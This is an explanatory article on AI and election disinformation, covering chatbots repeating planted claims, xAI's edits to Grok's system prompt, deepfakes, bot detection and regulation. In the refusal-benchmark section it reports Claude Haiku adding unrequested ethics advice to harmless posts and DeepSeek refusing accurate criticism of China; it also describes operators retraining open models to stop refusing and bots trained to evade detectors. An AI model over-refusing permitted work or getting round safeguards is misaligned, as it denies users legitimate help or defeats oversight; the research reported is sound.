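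Brandt argues that chatbots made the claim seem authoritative by presenting it as an answer, and helped it reach a much broader audience than social media posts could. The first point is persuasive, but there is no evidence for the second. The video spread widely on X, while nobody has published how many people asked a chatbot about it. Most who did had probably already heard the accusation. The chatbots therefore probably did more harm by falsely confirming the claim to people who tried to check it than by spreading it further. Brandt also doubts that the operators were targeting chatbots. Search engines had the same weakness in the previous decade, when they returned Kremlin propaganda on subjects with little reliable coverage.

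### The owners of the chatbots

Planted text can influence an answer here and there. The company that runs the chatbot can influence all of them.

News is still a minor use of chatbots. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, 7 per cent of people said they used them for news each week, and 15 per cent of those under 25. The Pew Research Center found the same year that 9 per cent of American adults, or roughly 24 million people, got news from chatbots at least sometimes. AI summaries in search results reach many people who don't use chatbots for news. In another Reuters Institute survey that year, of six countries, 54 per cent said they had seen an AI-written answer to a search in the past week.

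Publishers also lose readers to these summaries. Pew recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits, compared with 15 per cent when it didn't. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1 per cent of visits. Google disputed the method. The study also wasn't an experiment, so the difference may arise because Google shows summaries mostly for questions that a sentence can answer.

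Publishers have reported much larger losses. Data from the analytics company Chartbeat, which the Reuters Institute published in January 2026, show that Google searches sent news sites a third less traffic in November 2025 than a year earlier. AI summaries can't easily explain all of that. In Pew's data they appeared in only 18 per cent of searches. If clicks fall from 15 to 8 per cent in 18 per cent of searches, the overall fall is

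$$\frac{0.18 \times (15 - 8)}{15} \approx 8\%$$

Google has shown summaries more often since then, which would increase the effect. But November 2024 was the month of a presidential election, when people search for news far more than usual.

In the Omega story, free news channels bankrupt their competitors and the Omegas buy what is left. AI companies are taking readers from publishers without running newsrooms, and some pay publishers for content. OpenAI has such an agreement with the Washington Post. AI companies have a reason to keep some newsrooms alive, because a chatbot can't summarise a council meeting that no reporter attended. If local papers close anyway, there will be more data voids for others to fill.

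Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, provides the clearest evidence on whether owners use their control for politics. A chatbot follows a system prompt, a set of written instructions supplied before each conversation. Changing one sentence in it changes the answers for every user at once, without retraining. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee and removed the line. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had often promoted, in replies to questions about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that somebody had changed the prompt without authorisation, and started to publish its prompts.

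The clearest case came in July, when a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk called this idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day Grok's answer was low birth rates. The New York Times later put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that the changes up to 11 July had moved more than half of its answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, though some answers on social issues moved to the left.

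Musk's company could therefore change its chatbot's politics within days, but not very precisely. Earlier that month it had instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and on 8 July Grok praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update that made the chatbot imitate extremist posts. Users noticed the February, May and July incidents quickly because they were clumsy. A company that wanted to hide a slant would do better to leave out information, as Fox News and CNN did in Broockman and Kalla's study. It could also train the slant into the model, so that users could not find it by reading a published prompt.

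Governments can exercise the same control through the owners. Chinese rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and the chatbot made by the Chinese company DeepSeek refuses to discuss the 1989 killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square.

There is a little evidence that a slanted chatbot influences users even when it isn't openly trying to persuade them. For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues had about 300 Americans discuss political questions with a chatbot secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. People's views moved towards the chatbot's, even when these contradicted their own party's position. However, the researchers chose subjects most people knew little about, such as covenant marriage, and measured opinions straight afterwards. Nobody has followed the users of a slanted commercial chatbot through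 an election campaign.

Still, an owner's control of a chatbot comes closer to the takeover claim than fake accounts do. Fake accounts compete for attention with millions of real ones and usually lose, whereas people who ask a chatbot a question read its answer. The owner can change the answers for all users in an afternoon, without buying a newspaper or hiding thousands of identities. The owner may not need secrecy either, since Fox News continued to influence viewers who had had years to notice its slant.

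But in every case so far, people gave the orders, and the AI showed no sign of wanting to control the news. Several companies run popular chatbots, and Grok is much less widely used than ChatGPT, so nobody has the monopoly that the Omegas achieved. A user who suspects one chatbot can ask another the same question. In Pew's survey, only 2 per cent of American adults said they often got news from chatbots, so most of the people a slanted chatbot could reach would still get news elsewhere.

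## What harm can follow when few votes change?

After the midterms, Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies deepfakes at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat was a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results can't measure. A campaign that wins hardly any votes can also help a politician escape blame, frighten a critic into silence or ruin a private person's reputation. People did all of this before AI. The evidence is much stronger for some of these harms than for others.

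### Loss of trust

Someone who has seen a convincing fake has a reason to doubt the next real video. In an early British experiment, 2,005 people watched versions of a fake video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Of those who saw only a four-second clip, 15 per cent believed Obama had said it and 35 per cent weren't sure. Among people who saw the full video, which reveals the trick, 27.5 per cent weren't sure. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less, but the resulting loss of trust was only about 0.015 points on a four-point scale. Even this small effect may have another cause, because the researchers randomly assigned which video people saw but couldn't randomly assign who felt unsure.

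Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2025), in *After Deception*, showed 951 Germans either real or fake material, and afterwards told those who had seen the fake material that it was fake. That group then rated audio and video in general as less credible, while the other group's ratings didn't change. Suspicion is unsurprising just after people learn they were fooled, and the experiment doesn't show how long it lasts.

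*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, in which 17,199 readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* took one of two picture quizzes in early 2025. Readers asked to tell AI-generated images from real ones got only 28 per cent right, while those asked where the pictures were taken got 88 per cent right.

The AI quiz made readers much more concerned about misinformation. It also reduced their trust in news outlets and platforms, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, but only by about 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of trust to about the 48th. An earlier version of the study by Campante and colleagues put the drop at 0.1. Yet the same readers visited the newspaper's website 2.5 per cent more often over the next three days, and after five months about a third fewer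 of them had cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues suggest that a fairly reliable source becomes more valuable when everything else gets less reliable, even if people trust it slightly less.

This result is more reassuring about people who already have a newspaper they trust than about everyone else. Of the participants, 94 per cent were subscribers, and the increase in visits came from heavy readers, while light readers didn't change their habits.

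Some campaigns attack trust in elections directly. In 2024, the Russian operation Storm-1516 circulated a video that seemed to show ballots for Trump being destroyed in Pennsylvania, according to KIOS. Nobody has measured how such videos affect confidence in elections, and doing so would be difficult because American politicians were making similar accusations to far larger audiences.

AI probably adds something to this harm. Newspapers have printed lies for centuries, but forging a good video used to take money and skill, so video was stronger evidence than an article. The experiments suggest people have become a little less sure of what they see, but none shows a collapse of trust in genuine news.

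### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake when people know that fakes are common. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, credits the idea to the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron. They feared that educating the public about deepfakes would make such denials more believable.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this in five experiments with 15,287 Americans between 2021 and 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some watched the video and others read a transcript. They then saw either no response from the politician or a denial that the researchers had written. In one version, the politician said that nobody can know what is true these days. In the other,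 the politician blamed opponents, to give supporters a reason to defend him or her.

Both denials raised support for the politician among people who read the transcript, by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations in the two experiments that used both text and video. In the first of these, the share of people who said they wouldn't support the politician fell from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Calling the story fake also worked better than apologising. Against video, it showed a benefit in only one of four tests, when the politician blamed opponents just after the 2022 elections.

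Even where the denials worked, they didn't consistently make people disbelieve the scandal and generally didn't reduce trust in the media. Some participants may simply have liked a politician who fought back. The dividend was largest for reported quotations, where AI matters least, since a politician can accuse a newspaper of inventing a quotation whether or not deepfakes exist. In 2017 an American mayor, Jim Fouts, dismissed tapes of himself as "phony, engineered" although experts had authenticated them.

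The results for video are now several years old, and AI-made video has improved a great deal since. During the study, the share of participants who hadn't heard of deepfakes fell from 22 per cent in February 2021 to 8 per cent in November 2022. Viewers may now find it easier to believe that a damaging video is fake, especially if they want to. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) found that people often mistook real videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

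Politicians have noticed that they can dismiss genuine footage as AI. In September 2025, a video showed someone throwing a bag out of an upper window of the White House. Trump's staff had already indicated that the video was genuine and showed a contractor at work, but Trump told reporters it was probably AI. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just blame AI.

Dismissing a real recording as AI-generated doesn't always work. In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a leaked recording of him and two other men was AI-generated. Investigations found it authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, read 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's statement on X and found that 91 per cent distrusted it, while 2 per cent believed him. Many commenters argued that AI couldn't yet produce overlapping voices, local slang and inside jokes.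 That argument was reasonable in 2023 but gets weaker every year. Others pointed to Ardol's reputation. Popular replies to a disliked politician are a poor sample of public opinion, so this case doesn't show how often such claims fail.

A false claim that a video is fake can also do damage when it comes from someone other than the person in the video. Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had been ill abroad for months when his government released a video of him at the end of 2018. Opponents called it a deepfake, and a week later soldiers attempted a coup. Schiff and colleagues say the allegation helped spur it. But Bongo's long absence had already given people reason to be suspicious, and the plotters might have attempted the coup even without the video.

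### Silencing critics

Operators with no audience can still intimidate a critic effectively, because they need to reach only her, and she probably reads the replies to her own posts. To persuade a population, they would have to reach people who aren't looking for the message.

Darren Linvill thinks the Chinese network Spamouflage, for example, is better at harassing the Chinese diaspora than at persuading Americans. He told the Associated Press (2026) that its attacks are part of a wider effort by Beijing to silence views it dislikes. In 2023, American prosecutors charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security with using fake accounts to harass dissidents, and said the group had also disrupted dissidents' online meetings. The officers are believed to be in China, so no court has tested the evidence.

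Self-censorship is hard to observe because it consists of things people don't say, so researchers mostly have to ask people about it. *The Chilling* (2021), a UNESCO study by Julie Posetti and colleagues, surveyed 901 journalists in 125 countries. Of the women, 73 per cent had experienced online violence and 30 per cent said they had responded by censoring themselves on social media. About four in ten said that attacks on them seemed to be linked to an organised disinformation campaign. Journalists who had suffered abuse were probably more likely to answer the survey, and they couldn't always tell a government's accounts from ordinary trolls. The evidence that harassment silences people is consistent and believable, but we can't tell from it how much speech is lost, or how much of the loss is due to covert operations.

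AI makes this kind of work easier. It can write a thousand different insults in the target's own dialect. The Chinese police "cyber special operations" described earlier used it to monitor and profile critics. It can also produce sexual images of a woman who has never posed for any. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, reported in December 2024 that it found more than 35,000 mentions of fake sexual images of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women, on websites that host such material. Most people who make these images probably have no political plan, but an operator can use the same tools. People faked photographs long before AI, but it took effort, and few could have made a realistic fake video.

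An insulting message from an anonymous account frightens an exile mainly because the police in her home country can visit her parents. AI doesn't provide that power, so a government that lacks it, or a private group with a capable AI, would have much less to threaten critics with.

### Violence and panic

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport in north-west England. Within hours, posts on X claimed that he was a Muslim asylum seeker called "Ali Al-Shakati" who had arrived by boat. Channel3Now, a website that looked like an American news channel, repeated the false name, and accounts with large followings spread it. The attacker was born in Cardiff to Rwandan parents. The next evening, rioters in Southport attacked a mosque and the police. Over the following week, disorder spread to more than two dozen towns and cities, and crowds attacked hotels that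 housed asylum seekers.

The false claim clearly influenced which targets the rioters chose, since a crowd that knew only that a local teenager had killed three children would have had little reason to go to a mosque. It is much less clear that the claim caused the riots. Before the first riot began, police had said that the attacker came from Cardiff, and some of the worst violence took place on 3 and 4 August, after a judge had allowed the media to publish his real name. Many rioters may not have heard or believed the correction. Others were angry about immigration in general, whether or not the attacker was an immigrant.

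In 2025 the police inspectorate for England and Wales linked the disorder to deprivation, anger about migration policy, falling trust in the police and online incitement. It found no compelling evidence that any particular group had planned or coordinated the disorder. The BBC traced Channel3Now to people in several countries, apparently working for profit, and found no evidence of a link to the Russian state.

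Better evidence on amplification comes from Germany. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when anti-refugee posts became more common, attacks on refugees rose most in towns with heavy Facebook use. This difference disappeared during Facebook and internet outages. The posts seem to have turned existing hostility into more attacks, much as radio appears to have added to the killing in Rwanda. No comparable estimate exists for the Southport rumour, which everyone in the country could see at once.

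AI played a small part in Britain. One AI-generated picture, viewed about 900,000 times, showed men in Muslim dress outside Parliament, one of them waving a knife behind a crying child. But the rumour was just a name and a few words about a boat, which anyone could have written without AI.

In a smaller case, an AI-made image seems to have directly disrupted train services. After a minor earthquake in Lancashire in December 2025, a picture that seemed to show a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster circulated online. Network Rail stopped trains until its staff had inspected the bridge and found it intact, which delayed 32 services. A BBC journalist found signs that the picture was AI-generated. Network Rail would have had no reason to stop the trains without the picture, so the cause is much easier to establish here than in Southport. The disruption also ended within a few hours, because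 staff could check the bridge in person. A hoax telephone call might have had the same result, but a picture is more convincing, and this one took perhaps a minute to make.

### Harm to named people

The fake newscast about Sherrod Brown harmed the former intern it named, regardless of how many votes Brown lost. "It's my name, it's my reputation," she told the Associated Press, in a report published by Boston 25 News. She also objected that the video used her to harm Brown. She had to publicly deny something she had never said, and a future employer who searches for her name may find the story.

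Storm-1516 seems to have used the same method two years earlier. In a video from the 2024 campaign, a supposed former student accused Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, of sexual misconduct. The video used a real man's name, but his former employer confirmed that somebody else appeared on screen, according to ABC News' *Russia is behind viral disinformation targeting Walz, intelligence official says*. Some researchers suspected AI, but American officials would say only that someone had manipulated the video. Linvill told KPBS that the operation typically films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces. Face swapping means an actor no longer has to look like the person he impersonates.

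Experiments suggest that false accusations can harm a politician's reputation. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed made-up scandals about a politician to 2,085 people. Fake videos did serious damage, while text-only fakes did not. Videos made with ordinary editing did as much harm as deepfakes, which suggests that AI matters mainly because it makes such videos easier to produce. Journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage.

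Warning people about a deepfake doesn't entirely remove its influence. In the three experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, people watched a fake video of someone seeming to admit guilt. Even those who had read a specific warning, believed it and knew the video was fake were influenced by the video when they judged whether the person was guilty. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of earlier research, describes a similar result, in which a deepfake worsened viewers' opinions of a politician even though they didn't find it credible.

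Repetition may make the harm worse. In NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* (2025), a survey of 8,070 people found that those who had already seen a deepfake of Kim Kardashian on social media were more likely to believe its claim. But the researchers didn't control who had seen it, and people who dislike her may have been more likely both to see it and to believe it.

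A politician can answer an accusation on television, and voters know many other things about her, but a former intern has neither advantage. The experiments on strangers may therefore apply better to private people than to candidates.

### Is the alarm overstated?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI misinformation are overblown. They argue that producing more misinformation doesn't mean people will see more of it, because there is already far more than anyone wants to read, and a small minority consumes most of it. Better-looking fakes may matter little because crude ones already satisfy the people who seek them out. They also doubt that tailoring messages to individuals adds much. The campaigns exposed since then mostly support their point about volume, and the British persuasion experiments support their doubts about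 tailoring. But the paper was written before anyone had shown that a chatbot could out-argue champion debaters.

If they are right, the alarm itself does harm. In 2022, researchers showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong social media posts containing fact-checks, tips for spotting misinformation or news about the misinformation problem, and compared them with a group that saw none of these. In the United States, ordinary news coverage of the problem lowered belief in false claims by 0.14 points on a four-point scale, but also lowered belief in true claims by 0.125 points. Fact-checks lowered belief in true claims less, relative to their effect on false ones. Most of the posts didn't affect trust in institutions, and few had any clear effect in Hong Kong. In the United States, the only country with a follow-up, the effects had vanished a week later.

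The two American effects look about equal, but people see many more true stories than false ones. Suppose that 95 of every 100 stories someone reads are true, and that the coverage affects belief in all of them as it did in the experiment. The total gain and the total loss, in points of belief, are then

$$5 \times 0.14 = 0.7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 95 \times 0.125 \approx 11.9$$

so the loss of belief in true stories is about 17 times as large. The calculation treats every story as equally important, which is unfair to warnings that stop somebody from drinking bleach. Still, it shows why a frequent, vague warning can do more harm than the fakes it warns about.

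Ullrich Ecker and colleagues reply to such arguments in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think* (2024). They point to the false belief that Joe Biden stole the 2020 election, which contributed to the attack on the US Capitol. A falsehood that leaves most people unmoved can still be dangerous if it convinces a few thousand who are willing to act. This is a strong reply to arguments based on average effects, but the example is weaker evidence about AI because the most influential source of the claim was the sitting president.

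Sceptics can also underestimate the problem by counting only outright falsehoods. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024), Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much posts seen in early 2021 reduced Americans' intention to get vaccinated against Covid-19. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced it by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. Unflagged posts that cast doubt on vaccines, many of them accurate stories from established news outlets, reduced it by 2.28 points, because far more people saw them. One widely shared headline accurately reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination, but this didn't show that the vaccine had killed him. A count of deepfakes wouldn't include an AI campaign that helped stories like that one reach more people.

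## Can such campaigns be detected and stopped?

A filter for falsehoods wouldn't catch an AI campaign that spreads accurate but misleading stories. Defenders therefore also look for signs that someone is concealing who runs a campaign. They can try to stop a campaign when an operator asks a model for text or pictures, when fake accounts publish that material, or when people see it. Governments can require companies to do more at each stage.

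### Refusals and account bans

In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested how often language models help with state propaganda. They took harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources, left out any that a fact-check had found true, and asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting them. The requests ranged from a plain instruction to one that asked the model to play a news influencer. Another model judged the responses, counting each as compliant if it repeated the claim at full strength or made it worse. As a control, the researchers asked for posts about 50 harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics.

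| Model | Complied, propaganda | Complied, harmless facts | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | No |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | Yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78% | 97% | Yes |
| Ministral 3B | 88% | 95% | Yes |

Claude Haiku's low score is partly due to its caution about political posts in general. It often weakened even harmless posts by adding unrequested advice about journalistic ethics. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time but toned down the claim in 35 per cent of its responses. Refusals can also protect a government from legitimate criticism. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with only 18 per cent of requests about accurate criticisms of China.

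Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Ministral 3B is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, and the Ministral models added invented details in more than 60 per cent of their responses. An operator can also retrain a downloaded model not to refuse, as CopyCop's operators probably did, so even Kimi K3's fairly low score offers little protection.

Stricter commercial models may only slow a patient operator down. If a model complies with 9 per cent of requests and every attempt is independent, ten attempts have a 61 per cent chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts with the same claim aren't independent, so the true figure is probably lower. But many useful requests look harmless, so a model has no reason to refuse them. The Iranian operators behind Bogus Bylines asked ChatGPT to check a column against a newspaper's submission rules, as any freelance writer might.

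Safeguards for images are weaker than those for text. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Brennan Center tests between February and August 2026 in which all six chatbots declined to endorse false claims about elections, even when the testers pressed them. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) similarly found that no chatbot affirmed misleading claims more than 4 per cent of the time. These results are consistent with the chatbots' mistakes about James Talarico, since old rumours, such as those about rigged voting machines, don't fall into a data void.

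Every tool the Brennan Center asked for fake images, video or audio produced something convincing, including a picture of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box. Some tools changed one incriminating detail instead of refusing. Runway replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary mail, and Google's Gemini put the ballots back when the testers asked. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, report that when the centre repeated the image tests in October, only OpenAI had made real improvements. Its ChatGPT now responded to requests for scenes of election fraud with cartoons.

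That improvement didn't extend to every kind of fake. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT fabricó imágenes falsas de candidatos al Congreso de Estados Unidos* (2026), NewsGuard asked ChatGPT's newest image tool for 20 incriminating pictures of real candidates and got 16. With so few requests, the tool's true compliance rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes* (2026) quotes OpenAI's rule, which requires cartoons for images that show election interference or may discourage voting, so it doesn't cover a picture of a candidate at a party with Jeffrey Epstein.

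Making AI models better at refusing harmful requests would not affect most false stories. NewsGuard identified 30 viral falsehoods about the midterms from February onwards, and only 23 per cent of them used AI-generated images.

A company can ban an operator it catches, but the operator can open another account or switch to an open-weight model. There is little public evidence on how long a ban interrupts a campaign. The investigation behind a ban may be more useful than the ban itself. OpenAI could describe Dark Clark's fake manager, forged emails and payroll because the operators had typed so many of the details into ChatGPT. But a company that refuses every suspicious request may push operators towards models on their own computers, where nobody else can read what they type.

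### Finding coordinated accounts

Once a campaign starts posting, investigators can look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. The simplest sign is timing. Suppose that two unconnected accounts each post 20 times a day at random moments. The number of times a day one can expect them to post within ten seconds of each other is

$$20 \times 20 \times \frac{20}{86{,}400} \approx 0.09$$

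where 20 seconds is the width of the window (ten before and ten after) and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. That is about once every 11 days. If the two accounts do it 15 times in one day, chance is a poor explanation. A goal in a football match can make thousands of strangers post at once, however, so investigators look for accounts that keep coinciding on different subjects.

Shared text is another sign. One simple measure divides the number of different words that two posts have in common by the number of different words in both posts combined. Two copies of the same post score 1. Two invented posts, "The new dam will destroy our river" and "Our river won't survive this dam", share three words out of ten and score 0.3. Posts by two real opponents of the dam could easily get the same score.

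A language model can word the same message in thousands of ways. Software can compare the meaning of posts instead of their wording, but genuine campaigners also agree with one another, so similar meaning is much weaker evidence of coordination than identical wording. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms of AI-run accounts could also vary their slang, pictures and posting times to avoid looking synchronised.

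An account's history is harder to fake. Investigators check its creation date, any changes to its name or language, and which accounts it boosts. These checks exposed "Farmtown5" and the blog about Philippine culture. Operators can get around them by running personas for months before using them in a campaign, or by buying old accounts, but this takes time or money. Platforms can also see which accounts share a device, phone number or payment card.

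Outside researchers can't see those records, and they have lost access to much of the public data too. X ended free access to its data in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used to track posts.

The personas in a swarm can't differ in every way, because they have to promote the same cause. Those opposing the dam must all talk about it at some point, and investigators may notice that accounts with nothing else in common took up the subject in the same week. But a real protest movement looks much the same, so this evidence is seldom enough to justify closing accounts.

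Removal is often temporary, as with the Matryoshka accounts that X suspended. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, says in The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) that operators can also keep changing a post slightly until a version gets past the platform's rules.

### Can users spot the bots?

Users can report accounts they find suspicious. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed how well this worked on an experimental social network. Of its 305 accounts, 80 were bots promoting four political messages, such as support for a wealth tax. The bots were trained by trial and error to win people over while avoiding an automatic detector. The researchers recruited 225 Americans, but only 86 took an active part during the five-day experiment.

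Combining the participants' reports, with more weight given to people who had reported more accurately, produced an accuracy of 64.5 per cent. This method caught about half the bots, and about a third of the accounts it flagged belonged to real people. Nobody had reported 38 of the 80 bots. Participants got no better over the five days, though nobody told them whether their reports were right.

An accuracy of 64.5 per cent is only about 13 percentage points better than labelling every account a bot. One of the AI detectors in the study did that and was right 51.3 per cent of the time, so about half the accounts used to calculate accuracy must have been bots. The human figure also depended on the researchers already knowing which reporters were reliable, which a platform might not know.

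Existing AI detectors did worse than the participants, with accuracies of 39 to 56 per cent. After the researchers retrained them on data from the experiment, the best combination of detectors and human reports reached 79.5 per cent. A platform facing a new campaign wouldn't have such data at first.

Mistakes matter more when bots are rare. The participants wrongly flagged about 20 of the 225 human accounts, or 9 per cent. Suppose a platform has 50 bots among 1,000 accounts, and its users also catch half the bots and wrongly flag 9 per cent of real people. They would flag 25 bots and about 86 real people. Moderators can use such reports to decide which accounts to check, but a platform that closed every flagged account would mostly silence real people.

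### Labels, provenance and warnings

Labelling a picture or article as AI-made doesn't show viewers whether its content is true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested such labels on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024). An AI label made people slightly less likely to believe a headline, whether it was true or false. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. As described earlier, even when people believe a warning about a deepfake, it still has some influence on them.

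To help platforms recognise and label AI-generated media, companies have begun to attach provenance records to media files. A camera or AI tool records how it made the file and adds a digital signature that no longer matches if somebody alters the record or the picture. Taking a screenshot removes the record, and many platforms strip it when users upload a file. Some companies also hide a watermark in the picture itself, which survives more editing. But a missing record or watermark doesn't show whether a picture is genuine, since most genuine pictures have neither and an operator can use a model that adds neither.

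Two laws that took effect on 2 August 2026, one in California and one in the European Union, were meant to make AI-generated media easier to check. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined 13 companies whose products generate such media. Seven didn't seem to have a public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the test images made by the company's own AI. After the California law took effect, chatbots still failed to identify AI-generated images that the Brennan Center showed them.

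Warning people in advance works better, at least for rumours that defenders can predict. WashU (2026), a summary from Washington University in St. Louis, describes an experiment with 4,293 registered American voters before the 2024 election. Some first read a short AI-written article that explained and refuted a rumour, such as one about hacked voting machines. Others read about remote work. Everyone then read an article promoting the rumour, adapted from real Breitbart articles.

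Confidence in the rumour rose by 0.43 points on a ten-point scale among people who hadn't read the warning and fell slightly among those who had. The warning's total effect was 0.55 points, and some of it remained a week later. Once experts had refined the AI's instructions, its articles worked as well without further human review as with it, so election officials could produce such warnings cheaply.

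The method suits claims that recur at every election. It would have been useless against the accusation about Talarico, which nobody could have refuted before Storm-1516 invented it. Officials could warn voters to expect fake scandals in general, but such a vague warning could also make people doubt true stories.

### Laws and public bodies

The EU has the broadest rules. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to elections, submit to independent audits, publish an archive of their advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. The first platforms had to comply from August 2023, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for selling "verified" badges without checking who was behind the accounts and for obstructing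 researchers. Critics, including Republicans in the US Congress, say that the duty to reduce risks encourages platforms to suppress lawful speech.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is AI-generated. The same applies to AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and taken responsibility for it. According to Indicator, all AI providers in the EU must make their output detectable as AI-generated by 2 December 2026.

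The Act also classifies AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings stricter duties. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). All these rules bind companies that want to do business in Europe, but a covert operator in St Petersburg can ignore them. Their effect on such operations therefore depends mainly on what platforms and AI companies do.

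The United States has no comprehensive federal law on deepfakes. Campaigns & Elections' *Campaigns Need AI Guardrails Before the 2026 Midterms* notes that the Federal Election Commission declined in 2024 to write new rules for AI in campaign ads, though its existing rules on fraudulent misrepresentation can apply. By late 2025, 28 states had laws on deepfakes in political campaigns. Most of these laws require disclosure or restrict deceptive media for a set period before an election.

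California's AI Transparency Act covers much more than politics. It requires hidden markings and detectors for AI systems with over a million monthly users. However, TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains that these requirements cover images, video and audio but not text. They therefore don't affect the written posts and comments that make up most of a campaign's output.

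The stricter state laws conflict with the First Amendment, which protects even false political speech. MS NOW's *California’s solution to fight AI disinformation is worse than the problem* (2024) made this objection to two California laws against deceptive election content and added that they would also ban parodies. A federal judge struck down both laws in August 2025, finding that one violated freedom of speech and the other conflicted with a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post.

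Laws that predate AI can help when the culprit is within their jurisdiction. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Investigators traced the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant, and federal regulators fined him $6 million under rules on telephone calls. A jury acquitted him of criminal charges the following year.

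Tracing foreign operators is harder, and the US government has closed or cut most of the teams that did it publicly. In February 2025 the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. The government also put on leave staff at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, who had worked on election disinformation. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation, and in August the director of national intelligence announced deep cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center. The administration argued that such teams had wasted money or helped censor Americans.

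In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Hendrix (2026) interviews the Brennan Center's Lawrence Norden, who says election officials lost training, free security services and a network for sharing information about threats. Norden says many would refuse federal help even if the money returned, because they no longer trust the government. But Hendrix also heard state officials say they had filled the gaps in time for the midterms.

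Nobody has measured how much the cuts helped foreign operators. In 2024 federal officials quickly and publicly blamed Russia for the fake Georgia voter video. In 2026 most of the public evidence about similar fakes came from companies, journalists and universities, which can't intercept a foreign government's messages. But even well-staffed agencies had limited success. Doppelgänger was still targeting American voters two years after the Justice Department seized its web domains.

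### Proposed defences against swarms

Schroeder and colleagues don't expect any technical defence to be foolproof, but they want to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover. They propose that platforms monitor traffic continuously for unusual coordination, let outsiders audit the results, and offer users an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts likely to come from a swarm. No one would have to judge what is true. But the detector would still have to distinguish a swarm from a real protest, and operators could use false reports to get genuine opponents hidden.

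They also suggest that clearly labelled AI agents could answer a campaign with accurate information. They call this perhaps the most dangerous of their proposals, because a government could use the same agents against its critics. The agents would also need strict limits on how much they post, or they would crowd out human conversation too.

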